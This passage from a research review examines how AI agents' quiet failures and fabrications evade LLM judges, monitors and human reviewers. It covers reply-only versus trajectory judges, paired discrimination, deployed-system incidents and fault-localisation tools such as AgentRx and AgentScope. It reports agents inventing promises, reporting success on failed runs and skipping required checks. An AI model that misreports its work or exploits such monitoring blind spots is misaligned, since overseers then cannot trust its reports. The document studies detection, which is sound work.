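| Looked up a policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Paid without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
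| Paid the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Stopped before finishing | Yes | 100% | 66 | 96% | 96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 16 | 18% | 18 |
| None (clean runs) | – | 33% | – | 0% | – |

### Why the reply-only judge can't do better

The reply-only judge appears to catch 74% of the refunds paid without an eligibility check, but this is an illusion. Call the request $g$ and the reply $a$, and let $g_0$ and $a_0$ be the request and reply in the matching clean run. If the fault leaves the reply unchanged, then

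$$(g,a) = (g_0,a_0) \quad \Rightarrow \quad P(\text{flag} \mid g,a) = P(\text{flag} \mid g_0,a_0)$$

The judge gets identical input from the faulty run and the clean one, so it is equally likely to flag either. A stronger model can't change this unless it gets more information, for example by querying the database. In the experiment, the judge gave both runs the same verdict, confidence score and explanation in all 151 such pairs that Mohammadi could compare.

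The proof applies to fabrication too. If an agent invents a total of 41,200 and happens to be right, it may send the same sentence as an agent that queried the database. A judge that reads only the reply can't tell those runs apart.

The proof doesn't show how often real faults leave the reply unchanged. Mohammadi designed the experiment so that 200 of its 300 faults did. For instance, when the agent paid the wrong amount, the reply still stated the right one. A real agent would probably have stated the amount it paid, which might have given an attentive judge a clue.

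### Why detection rates can mislead

Mohammadi's remedy is paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from. Let $b_{10}$ be the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, $b_{01}$ the number in which it flags only the clean one, and $n$ the total number of pairs:

$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

For example, the reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 replies with an invented promise, but it also flagged 17 of the 50 original replies. Its 50% detection rate therefore overstates how well it distinguished between them. It flagged only the faulty run in ten pairs and only the clean run in two, so its paired discrimination was (10 − 2) / 50, or 0.16.

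A judge that flags runs at random, or flags every run, scores about zero on this measure. A second step-checking judge, which used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It detected 99% of the faults, which would make it the best judge in the study by detection rate alone, but it also flagged every clean run.

The reply-only judge's detection rates varied between fault types because it flagged refunds more often than escalations, even in clean runs. It flagged 23 of 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed order. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occurred only where a refund was due, so their detection rates were high.

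When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that ran the model, detection rates for faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Paired discrimination was zero in both tests.

False alarms matter even more outside the experiment, where most runs may be fine. Overall, the reply-only judge flagged 61.3% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones. If 5% of a firm's runs were faulty, the probability that a flagged run really had a fault would be

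$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.613}{0.05 \times 0.613 + 0.95 \times 0.33} \approx 0.09$$

In 1,000 runs, the judge would flag about 31 of the 50 faulty ones and 314 of the 950 clean ones. Staff would have to read about 11 flagged runs to find one fault, and the judge would still miss 19 faults.

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but with so few runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval). If the rate were that high and 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be correct.

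### When the judge reads every step

When given the full trajectory, the same 14B model flagged all 200 faults that had left the reply unchanged. This shows that a fault that is invisible in the reply can be easy to find in the trajectory.

The judge missed 41 of 50 invented promises, which are fabrications in the narrow sense. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure.

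The judge mentioned the reply in its explanation for 39 of the 41 misses, so it hadn't simply overlooked it. In at least 11 misses, it named the invented promise and accepted it. The experiment used only four such promises. The judge caught an apology with a €10 voucher all eight times, but only one of the 42 faults that used the other three promises. The 18% detection rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of promises.

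A majority vote of three attempts didn't help. For 32 of the 42 promises the vote missed, none of the three attempts flagged the run. A simple program that checked eight rules missed all 50 promises, because none of its rules covered the text of the reply.

The two original judges differed in what they saw and in what they had to do, so Mohammadi later tested the four possible combinations:

| What the judge saw | What it had to do | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, invented promises |
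|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Whole trajectory | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Whole trajectory | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.18 |

For faults that left the reply unchanged, detection depended mostly on whether the judge saw the trajectory, though the instruction also mattered. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds with a skipped check or a wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order instead of the policy. Neither instruction solved the problem with invented promises.

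There are good reasons not to expect perfect scores elsewhere. The runs were short, each had a single planted fault, and the judge had the written procedure. The judge's instructions also defined each kind of failure and gave examples of three kinds that exactly matched the planted faults, such as looking up the order a second time instead of the policy. When a lookup used an invented product code, the judge could see the resulting error. However, both models are old and small, and a current model might check the promises more reliably.

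The step-checking judge did much worse with a real agent. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 cases itself, and a program found faults in 13 of the runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13, while the reply-only judge flagged 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs the program had passed, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. Some of the flags on passed runs may have been right, because the program couldn't detect wrong lookups or invented promises.

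### Tests with longer runs and newer models

Newer models also struggle with agent trajectories. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from six families on finding planted errors in English and Chinese. Half of the examples had no error, so guessing would score about 50%, and a model that answered "uncertain" got half a point.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about 84% accurate on passages with altered facts. On agent trajectories, the best score was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Qiu and colleagues explain that a model can often use what it learned in training to recognize a false fact, but to judge a trajectory it has to compare different parts of a long context.

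This is the best evidence here that faults are harder to detect in agent runs than in text, but it doesn't isolate quiet failures, because the planted faults included invented premises and tool names as well as misread results. The errors in text and in agent runs may also have differed in difficulty for other reasons.

How hard a fault is to detect may depend on how clear the rules are. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a language model and a human reviewer independently looked for faults in 225 runs by industrial agents. Their agreement was moderate to substantial on procedural and factual faults, but only slight on faults of reference and logic. A skipped step is relatively easy to agree on if the procedure is written down. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong, and the model sometimes mistook an agent's honest report of a tool failure for a fabrication.

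Agents that check other agents' work miss both quiet failures and fabrications. Wang and colleagues identified 44 failed runs in which an agent had wrongly approved a result. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 runs, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. The checking agent would have had to check where a claimed fact came from to catch the fabrications, and compare the brief with the user's request to catch a defective brief.

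### What people notice

People seem to report fabrications more often than subtler errors, but this may be because fabrications are easier to confirm. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students about errors they had seen in AI answers. Wrong or non-existent sources were the most common complaint, making up nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems. Other invented information came second.

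Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that these complaints dominate because students can check whether a source exists, while recognizing flawed reasoning takes expertise. The survey can't test this because it relied on students' memories, mostly of ordinary chatbots, and students couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed.

Controlled studies avoid that problem because the researchers know where the faults are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some failed a set of checks, and some passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

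They readily noticed the visible failures but fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each review got:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
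| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but much of it was too general to help. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

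Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results for the first three tasks. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests and interpreted them better. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Participants could read and run the code containing these defects, so the defects were probably easier to investigate than a fault hidden in a long trajectory.

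Seeing how an agent worked can help people detect failures. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to judge whether an agent had completed a task correctly. In some sessions, participants saw only a chat window with a progress list and the final output. In others, they could also open a diagram of the agent's steps.

| Error in the run | Right with chat only | Right with the diagram |
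|---|---|---|
| Accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Read the existing reviews but added the old ones again | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The diagram helped most with the misdirected articles, because the error was visible in its structure. It helped less with the fictional place, which a reviewer could recognize only by questioning the content of a job applicant's CV. People who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared different sources of evidence were right in 17 of 23.

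However, every run in this comparison contained an error, so a person who rejected everything would have been right every time. Like the raw detection rates for judges, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from greater suspicion. Few studies of human reviewers report both how often they catch errors and how often they flag correct work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and wrongly flagged 10% of its correct assessments. At those rates, if 5% of the assessments were wrong, fewer than one in five of the experts' flags would be right.

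A description of the agent's steps can also make people too trusting. In the second of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm reviewed answers using one of three summaries. They identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative.

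The third study tested an improved interface based on the list. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the standard one, which isn't a meaningful difference in such a small study. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

People missed made-up values too. In the first of these studies, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. None of these studies gave people matching sets of fabrications and quiet failures, so we can't tell from them which kind people miss more often.

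### Where the evidence is

Where the evidence is located explains these results better than whether the fault is a quiet failure or a fabrication. Either kind of fault can appear in any row of this table.

| Evidence | Example of a quiet failure | Example of a fabrication | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reply | The agent gives a total labelled "refund requests" when the manager asked for refunds paid | The agent cites a paper that doesn't exist | Compare the reply with the request and look up its claims |
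| Only in the trajectory | The agent pays the right refund without checking eligibility | The agent reports a total without making a query | Compare the steps with the rules, the request and the reply |
| In neither | A figure changes after the agent reads it | Another program passes the agent an invented figure as an ordinary tool result | Check the original source or an independent one |

When the evidence is in the reply, a reader may find the fault without seeing how the agent worked, though this takes some effort and knowledge. A citation is easy to look up, but a manager who doesn't know the firm's records may not notice a wrong label.

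When the only evidence of a failure is in the trajectory, access to the trajectory makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label failed runs, and in 72% of them the model found earlier evidence that contradicted the error. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all the failed runs, no agent acted on that evidence.

Trained people also find it difficult to identify the wrong steps in a failed run. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators independently marked these steps in 50 failed runs totalling 1,373 steps. They had practised on other runs and had to give evidence for each error, but their agreement was only 0.538 on Fleiss' kappa (a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two people).

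When neither the reply nor the trajectory contains evidence of the failure, the proof about reply-only judges also applies to judges that read trajectories. For example, an agent that reads a refund total just before it is corrected can leave the same trajectory and reply as an agent whose total is still correct, so no judge that reads only the trajectory and reply can tell the two runs apart.

Querying the database again would reveal the correction, but not a silent tool error that happens every time, such as a missing second page of results. The reviewer would need a separate record, such as the firm's payment ledger, to find that error.

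## How long do quiet failures last in systems in use, and who finds them?

Quiet failures in deployed systems have lasted from hours to months, and people often find them by noticing something odd in the output. In the most detailed record, which covers a single personal assistant, failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output found about 70% of them. Company reports and data from Microsoft also show people finding faults that automated checks missed, but they don't show how common quiet failures are in deployed agents.

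### Twenty-two failures in one assistant

Wu studied the assistant in *When Errors Become Narratives*. It has run on one Mac since early March 2026, mainly using Qwen3 models, and messages its owner over WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, save notes and send digests. By June it had 4,286 automated tests of its code and 827 further checks of its setup and operation.

Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated indicator showed a healthy system. Each has a written account that traces the failure from its trigger to what the user saw. Wu sorted the incidents into five classes by how the error escaped notice:

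| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text-processing tool stopped at an invalid character, which shut down a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A program expected a fixed number of lines per item from the model. When the model left one out, users got messages with a separator as the title |
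| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | An evening digest failed two days running because a provider's free quota had run out, but the alert said only "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication from polluted context | 4 | A model turned error messages into a report of a "platform crisis" |
| Missed operation or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days |

Most of these were faults in the ordinary software around the model, so the study covers much more than an agent's own mistakes. But one failure began with the agent, which saved some "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The file looked like an ordinary place for notes, but the harness treated any text in it as a signal to make the model reply with a bare acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. Another program removed such acknowledgements from outgoing messages, so the user's messages got no reply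 for 13 hours, although every program was working as designed.

The 60-day failure lasted so long partly because the diagnostic tools failed too. macOS was blocking scheduled programs from the external drive, and it also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding the refusals in the operating system's log. The empty results were silent tool errors that misled Wu, as they might have misled an agent.

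### Gray failure in cloud computing

Engineers knew about failures like these long before language models. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes them in Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It defines a gray failure as one where at least one application using a system detects that the system is unhealthy, while the system's own monitor reports that it is healthy.

| | User sees no problem | User sees a problem |
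|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports health** | No failure, or a minor hidden one | Gray failure |
| **Monitor reports a fault** | Early warning or false alarm | Ordinary failure, and repair can begin |

In one type of incident, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) lost its network connection. Azure's monitor still received regular signals that the machine was running, because they travelled by a local route rather than the broken connection. Repairs didn't begin until a customer complained.

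Wu's incidents have the same gap between monitor and user, but a language model's output can also hide the problem from the user. A user whose virtual machine has lost its connection knows that something is wrong, while one who receives a fluent report of a platform crisis may not. If neither the monitor nor the user detects a problem, the incident falls in the same cell of the table as a healthy system. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" and regards it as worse than gray failure.

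### How an error page became a platform crisis

The false report came from a nightly job that used language models to summarize about 290 notes and look for connections between them. Wu traced it to a single malformed character:

1. Some text collected from the web contained the character, and the program writing a request to the model stopped partway through.
2. The service received an incomplete request and returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
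3. A logging function printed the error to the output channel that normally carried the summaries.
4. The calling program saved everything in that channel, so the store of summaries filled up with error messages.
5. Another model call, with instructions to find patterns in the summaries, read the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face.
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

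The error in step 2 was loud, but it became quiet in steps 3 and 4, when a program stored it as ordinary data. In step 5 it led to a fabrication, a story of a crisis that nothing in the context supported. Someone who examined only the digest would count one fabrication and miss the quiet failure that caused it.

It might also lead to the wrong repair. Wu's most important change was to send the diagnostic messages to a separate channel, so they could no longer mix with the summaries. This stopped the failure without changing the model.

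In another incident, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were the assistant's own message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software design, and the model told them to change the Mac's security settings. A third fabrication started from true information. The model received a list of research papers relevant to the user's project, inferred that the project had been released, and announced a version number that existed only in an internal record of changes.

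Wu counts a fourth case, but no model wrote the false content. When a weekly review failed, a backup script sent leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that the model had succeeded.

Wu argues that the models behaved as their training had prepared them to, and that the fault lay in the text the system gave them. That seems right about what to repair, but the model had some part in the platform crisis, since it could have reported that its notes were full of error messages. Agents in Kraishan's tests usually reacted to explicit error messages, but those messages were returned by the agents' own calls. Here they were labeled as research notes, which may have made them harder to recognize.

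### How long the failures lasted and who noticed

Failures stayed silent longest where no test ran, such as in the operating system's permissions or the monitoring of other monitors. Wu found no link between how long a failure stayed silent and how complicated the faulty code was. Finding a silent failure typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

The paper's published range of 13 hours to 60 days isn't exact at the lower end, because it also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed. The upper end is limited by the system's age, since no failure could have stayed silent for longer than the roughly three months it had been running.

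A person found about 70% of the failures by looking at the output as a user would and noticing, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or that yesterday's analysis had never arrived. Wu later set aside 30 minutes a week for this and continued to find more failures this way than through automated checks. The table that gives the 70% figure lists other ways of finding failures only as "high" or "rising".

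The tests found almost none of the 22 failures, partly because Wu included only failures that had a silent phase. A fault that a test caught straight away wouldn't be in the study.

A similar problem affects Wu's audit of the rule checks, which covered the first 15 incidents:

| Question | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Could the existing checks have fully caught it beforehand? | 0 (0%) |
| Did they give a partial warning? | 2 (13%) |
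| Would checks added afterwards block the same kind of failure? | 13 (87%) |

In 12 of the 15 cases, the failure involved something that nobody had thought to check. Wu concludes that such checks can stop old failures from returning but can't predict new ones. The 0% is weak evidence that they can't predict new failures, because Wu selected incidents that the checks had missed. The 87% is an assessment by the people who wrote the new checks, and it counts any check that was at least half effective.

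The study is also limited because it covers one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build and run the system, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Claude also helped write the incident accounts and drafted the paper. Wu published the accounts and the code, so others can check the counts and dates, but they cannot check whether the owner overlooked something.

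The study includes only failures that somebody had already found, which is its most serious limit for estimating how long failures last. Failures still undiscovered in June could have lasted much longer.

### A failure the June study missed

At least one quiet failure lasted about five months. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes two jobs that passed the wrong options to the program that saved notes. The program discarded each note's content, stored the name of an option instead, printed "recorded" and reported success. This happened 327 times, and the worthless notes went into the search index, the weekly review and the nightly digest.

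Wu found the fault on 28 September, when an unrelated question led to a count that should have been positive but was zero. Five months earlier was late April, so the failure had probably already begun when Wu was collecting incidents for the June study. It went unnoticed for more than twice as long as any failure in that study.

The October paper also describes a nightly digest that was presented as an analysis of 19 sources, although four had never reached the model. A program had cut off the end of an alphabetical list to save space. The model couldn't have detected the missing sources, and a reader would have had to compare the digest with the model's input to notice.

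Wu built an automatic observer to take over some of the reading people had been doing. It applies five fixed rules to the system's output, such as checking for error codes in text meant for users. If a rule flags something, a language model examines the text and must support any problem it reports with an exact quotation.

Wu labelled 24 incidents, including the original 22, to see what such an observer could find. Only three were clearly detectable, and another five were partly detectable. The other 16 left nothing in the content sent to the user that a reader could have recognized as wrong. This seems to conflict with the finding that people reading the output discovered about 70% of failures. Part of the explanation may be that people can notice a missing message, which the observer can't do because it only judges messages that exist.

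In offline tests, the fixed rules caught all six examples based on past failures and raised no false alarms on four sound texts. They missed all four examples of new kinds of fabrication, such as an invented conference acceptance. The observer reported nothing during 12 days of full operation in July and August. Wu had committed in advance to treating such a result as an absence of evidence, so the paper gives no figure for the observer's accuracy in use.

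A count in early October showed 56 more daily records without a report. In that period, Wu noticed that a digest contained a made-up credibility label for one source and rated a social media post too highly. The observer's five rules could detect neither mistake, so Wu added a sixth.

The observer had ten quiet failures of its own by the end of the main study. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document and reported that the document was cut off. In another, its test program added invented failures to the real record for about two months. Wu found most of the ten by reading the code, checking the data or questioning the observer's reports.

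Reading code became more important in the system as a whole. Between August and the end of September, Wu examined each monitoring program by asking what it would report if the thing it monitored had already failed. One program that checked a log for tampering would report success even if someone had deleted the entire log. A weekly health report had been green for three months while testing a backup model instead of the main one.

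### Incidents at Anthropic and Amazon

Teams of professional developers miss quiet failures too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why its coding agent, Claude Code, got worse for some users in March and April 2026. One cause was a bug in how the harness managed context.

If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, to reduce the cost of resuming. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but increasingly lost its record of why it had made earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

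The bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April. It had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says user reports allowed it to find the problems, although these were hard to tell from ordinary complaints at first. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two models review the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

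The failure was quiet in that it raised no error, but many users could tell that something was wrong. That makes it closer to gray failure than to the platform crisis, and may explain why it ended after 15 days.

Outdated information contributed to an incident at Amazon in March 2026. Amazon said publicly that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The incident was one of several recent outages affecting its shopping website and app. The company attributed it to user error, which its systems had allowed to spread too widely, and said that none of the outages involved code written by AI.

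Press reports give AI a larger role. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, relays a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Roytburg also reports that the website had four severe incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Neither account identifies which outage followed the advice from the wiki, so the six-hour outage can't be attributed to that advice.

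By Amazon's account, the advice was a quiet failure that became visible when the engineer acted on it. Without the outage, perhaps nobody outside the company would have heard about the outdated page. It isn't publicly known how long the page had been wrong or whether the tool had given other engineers the same advice.

### Evidence from many systems

Larger datasets give a better idea of who reports failures, but they mix quiet failures with loud ones. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Automated monitors reported the rest.

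Chen and colleagues suggest that many monitors were adapted from tools for other services and couldn't detect bad answers from a model. Nearly half of the AI services were also still in development or preview, which could explain some of the gap. The AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control. The AI services supplied models through the cloud, and most of their incidents involved slow performance or failed deployments, so the 38.3% isn't comparable with Wu's 70%.

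Teams that run agents also rely heavily on people to judge the results. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agents in regular or trial use and interviewed 20 teams. They found that 74% of the agents depended mainly on human evaluation and 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

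Short runs give people more chances to catch mistakes, but Pan and colleagues didn't measure how many mistakes people caught. In the controlled study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left most silent defects unfixed. The survey by Pan and colleagues also dates from 2025, and many agents now work for longer without supervision.

Public incident collections can't provide the missing rate either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving agents that became public between 2022 and 2026. A generative AI agent took some action in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) led to actual harm. Many other records come from researchers who demonstrated a weakness or reported it to the developer, so Kumar and colleagues warn that the 24% describes their collection, not the risk of using an agent.

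Wu argues that every incident report should state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. If companies routinely published those two facts, researchers could test whether the pattern in Wu's assistant holds elsewhere, although their data would still leave out failures that nobody had found.

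## How well can the faulty step be found or prevented?

Programs can often find the faulty step in a short failed run, but in long runs they usually pick the wrong one. Prevention works best when somebody can write the requirement as a fixed rule, such as checking eligibility before paying a refund. Interrupting an agent because it seems likely to fail can do more harm than good.

In the refund example, a reviewer might have to decide whether a run is faulty, locate the step that caused the fault (such as the query to the wrong table), or stop the wrong figure before it reaches the manager. These are separate tasks, and a method can do well at one and badly at the others.

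### Deciding whether a run is faulty

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested many detection methods on a mix of failed and successful runs. It measured each method by AUC, the probability that the method gives a random failed run a higher suspicion score than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best method reached 0.850 on 376 coding runs but only 0.665 on 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench.

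Many failed runs end with the agent reporting success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, among agents that explicitly signal completion, such runs made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Simple classifiers detected them well. One based on the sequence of tool calls had an AUC of 0.95 on AppWorld, and one based on the words of the closing message had an AUC of 0.83 on τ²-bench. The classifiers were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so a firm would probably need labelled runs of its own.

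In both studies, a run counts as faulty only if the outcome is wrong, so these scores say little about corrupt successes.

### The cost of finding the step by hand

People take a long time to locate a fault. The annotators who labelled 170 failed runs for Barke and colleagues averaged 20 to 24 minutes per run, depending on the setting, and spent 62.5 hours in total. At that pace, labelling 1,000 failed runs would take more than 360 hours.

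The Who&When dataset took even longer per run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Three experts spent 84.3 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes each, and were unsure of 15–30% of their own labels. They were looking for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

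$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

$Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. $\tau$ is the original run, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find these steps. It did best when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, but it still identified the correct step only 14.2% of the time on average. It named the responsible agent more often, in 53.5% of runs with the best method for that task.

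The average combines two groups of runs. In 126 runs, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question, and no run had more than ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and had up to 130 steps. Without the correct answer to the task, GPT-4o found the faulty step in 15.3% of the generated teams' runs and 8.8% of Magentic-One's. Random guessing would have found it in 19.1% and 4.2%. In the longest runs, accuracy was close to zero.

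### How AgentRx finds the critical step

AgentRx is the diagnostic program that Barke and colleagues built to do their annotators' work. It gives a language model specific evidence to consider, in addition to the log:

1. It converts the log into a standard format.
2. It derives constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should meet. Some come from the tool definitions and any written policy. Others come from the task and the run so far, and AgentRx adds these as it moves through the steps.
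3. It tests each constraint at the steps where it applies. A program checks exact conditions, such as whether two numbers match, and a language model checks conditions that depend on meaning.
4. It logs every violation with its step number and the evidence.
5. A judge reads the run, the log and a checklist of root causes, then chooses the critical step. The judge can overrule a violation that doesn't seem to matter.

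In one run, a shopping agent looked up a product and told the customer that there were "11 available T-shirt options". AgentRx created a constraint that this number must match the number of available options in the tool's response, then recounted them. The numbers differed, so it logged a violation along with the part of the run that contradicted the agent. A short program can catch this kind of misread result, which someone reading only the reply would miss.

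The table shows how often AgentRx found the exact step, compared with the same judge working without the constraints or checklist.

| Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed group | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Barke and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 75% over earlier work, an adapted version of the Who&When method that found 18.8% of the faulty steps on τ-bench. The average relative gain over the judge alone is about 19%. The table uses the best version of AgentRx for each setting. On Flash, that version used only the checklist, and adding the violations lowered accuracy to 80.2%.

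The constraints helped most with misread results. On τ-bench, the judge identified the right root cause for two thirds of these with the checklist alone, and for all of them when it also had the constraint violations. It never identified the failures in which the agent lacked information, which made up a third of the τ-bench runs. A constraint can compare two things in the log, but it may be harder to write one that detects a question the agent should have asked.

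AgentRx can also pick the wrong step when the violation it finds is real. In one Magentic-One run, the agent directing the work treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't. AgentRx instead picked a much later step, 51, where a content filter blocked the run. A diagnosis cost about $0.18 when AgentRx generated its constraints in a single pass, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

### How AgentScope uses a graph

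AgentScope, the program by Bi and colleagues, first turns the agent's run into a graph. Each point summarizes one step's purpose, its action and any signs of trouble, and links show how the steps depend on each other. The program can then compare related steps without giving a model the whole log at once.

AgentScope checks the graph against invariants, conditions that should hold throughout a run. It has one for each of its ten failure modes. For example, an action should fit the purpose stated in the step before it:

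$$\text{violation} \iff \exists\, t : \neg\,\text{aligned}(\text{purpose}_{t-1},\ \text{action}_t)$$

AgentScope uses a language model to check whether an agent's action matches its stated purpose. If the stated purpose is to read the refund policy but the agent looks up the order again, the invariant fails. AgentScope collects all the violations it finds, then picks the one that best explains the failed outcome.

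Bi and colleagues tested it on Who&When and on AgentErrata, their own set of 303 runs with planted faults. These are the results when the methods didn't have the correct answer to the task:

| Test | GPT-5.1 alone | AgentScope with GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata, type of failure | 18.15% | 45.87% |
| AgentErrata, exact step | 3.63% | 31.35% |
| Who&When, generated teams, exact step | 25.40% | 25.40% |
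| Who&When, Magentic-One, exact step | 24.14% | 22.41% |

For Who&When, the middle column gives results for GPT-5.1 reading one step at a time, which worked better than reading everything at once. AgentScope's large advantage on AgentErrata therefore disappeared on Who&When, although it beat step-by-step reading there with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2.

AgentErrata may favour AgentScope because the researchers planted the same ten kinds of fault that AgentScope's invariants check for. Who&When may put AgentScope at a disadvantage because the labels usually mark an early mistake, while AgentScope chooses the most consequential one, which may come later in the same chain of errors.

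AgentScope was more accurate on the generated teams than on Magentic-One with all three models. Short runs have fewer steps to choose from, and the evidence is closer together. AgentScope's highest published accuracy is 77.78%, on the generated teams, with any answer within three steps of the label counted as correct. With that tolerance, answering "step 5" in a ten-step run would be correct for any fault from step 2 to step 8.

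AgentScope can also be slow. It took about 25 seconds to diagnose a run with four steps, but 750 seconds and 242 model calls to diagnose one with 120 steps.

### Planted faults and apparent successes

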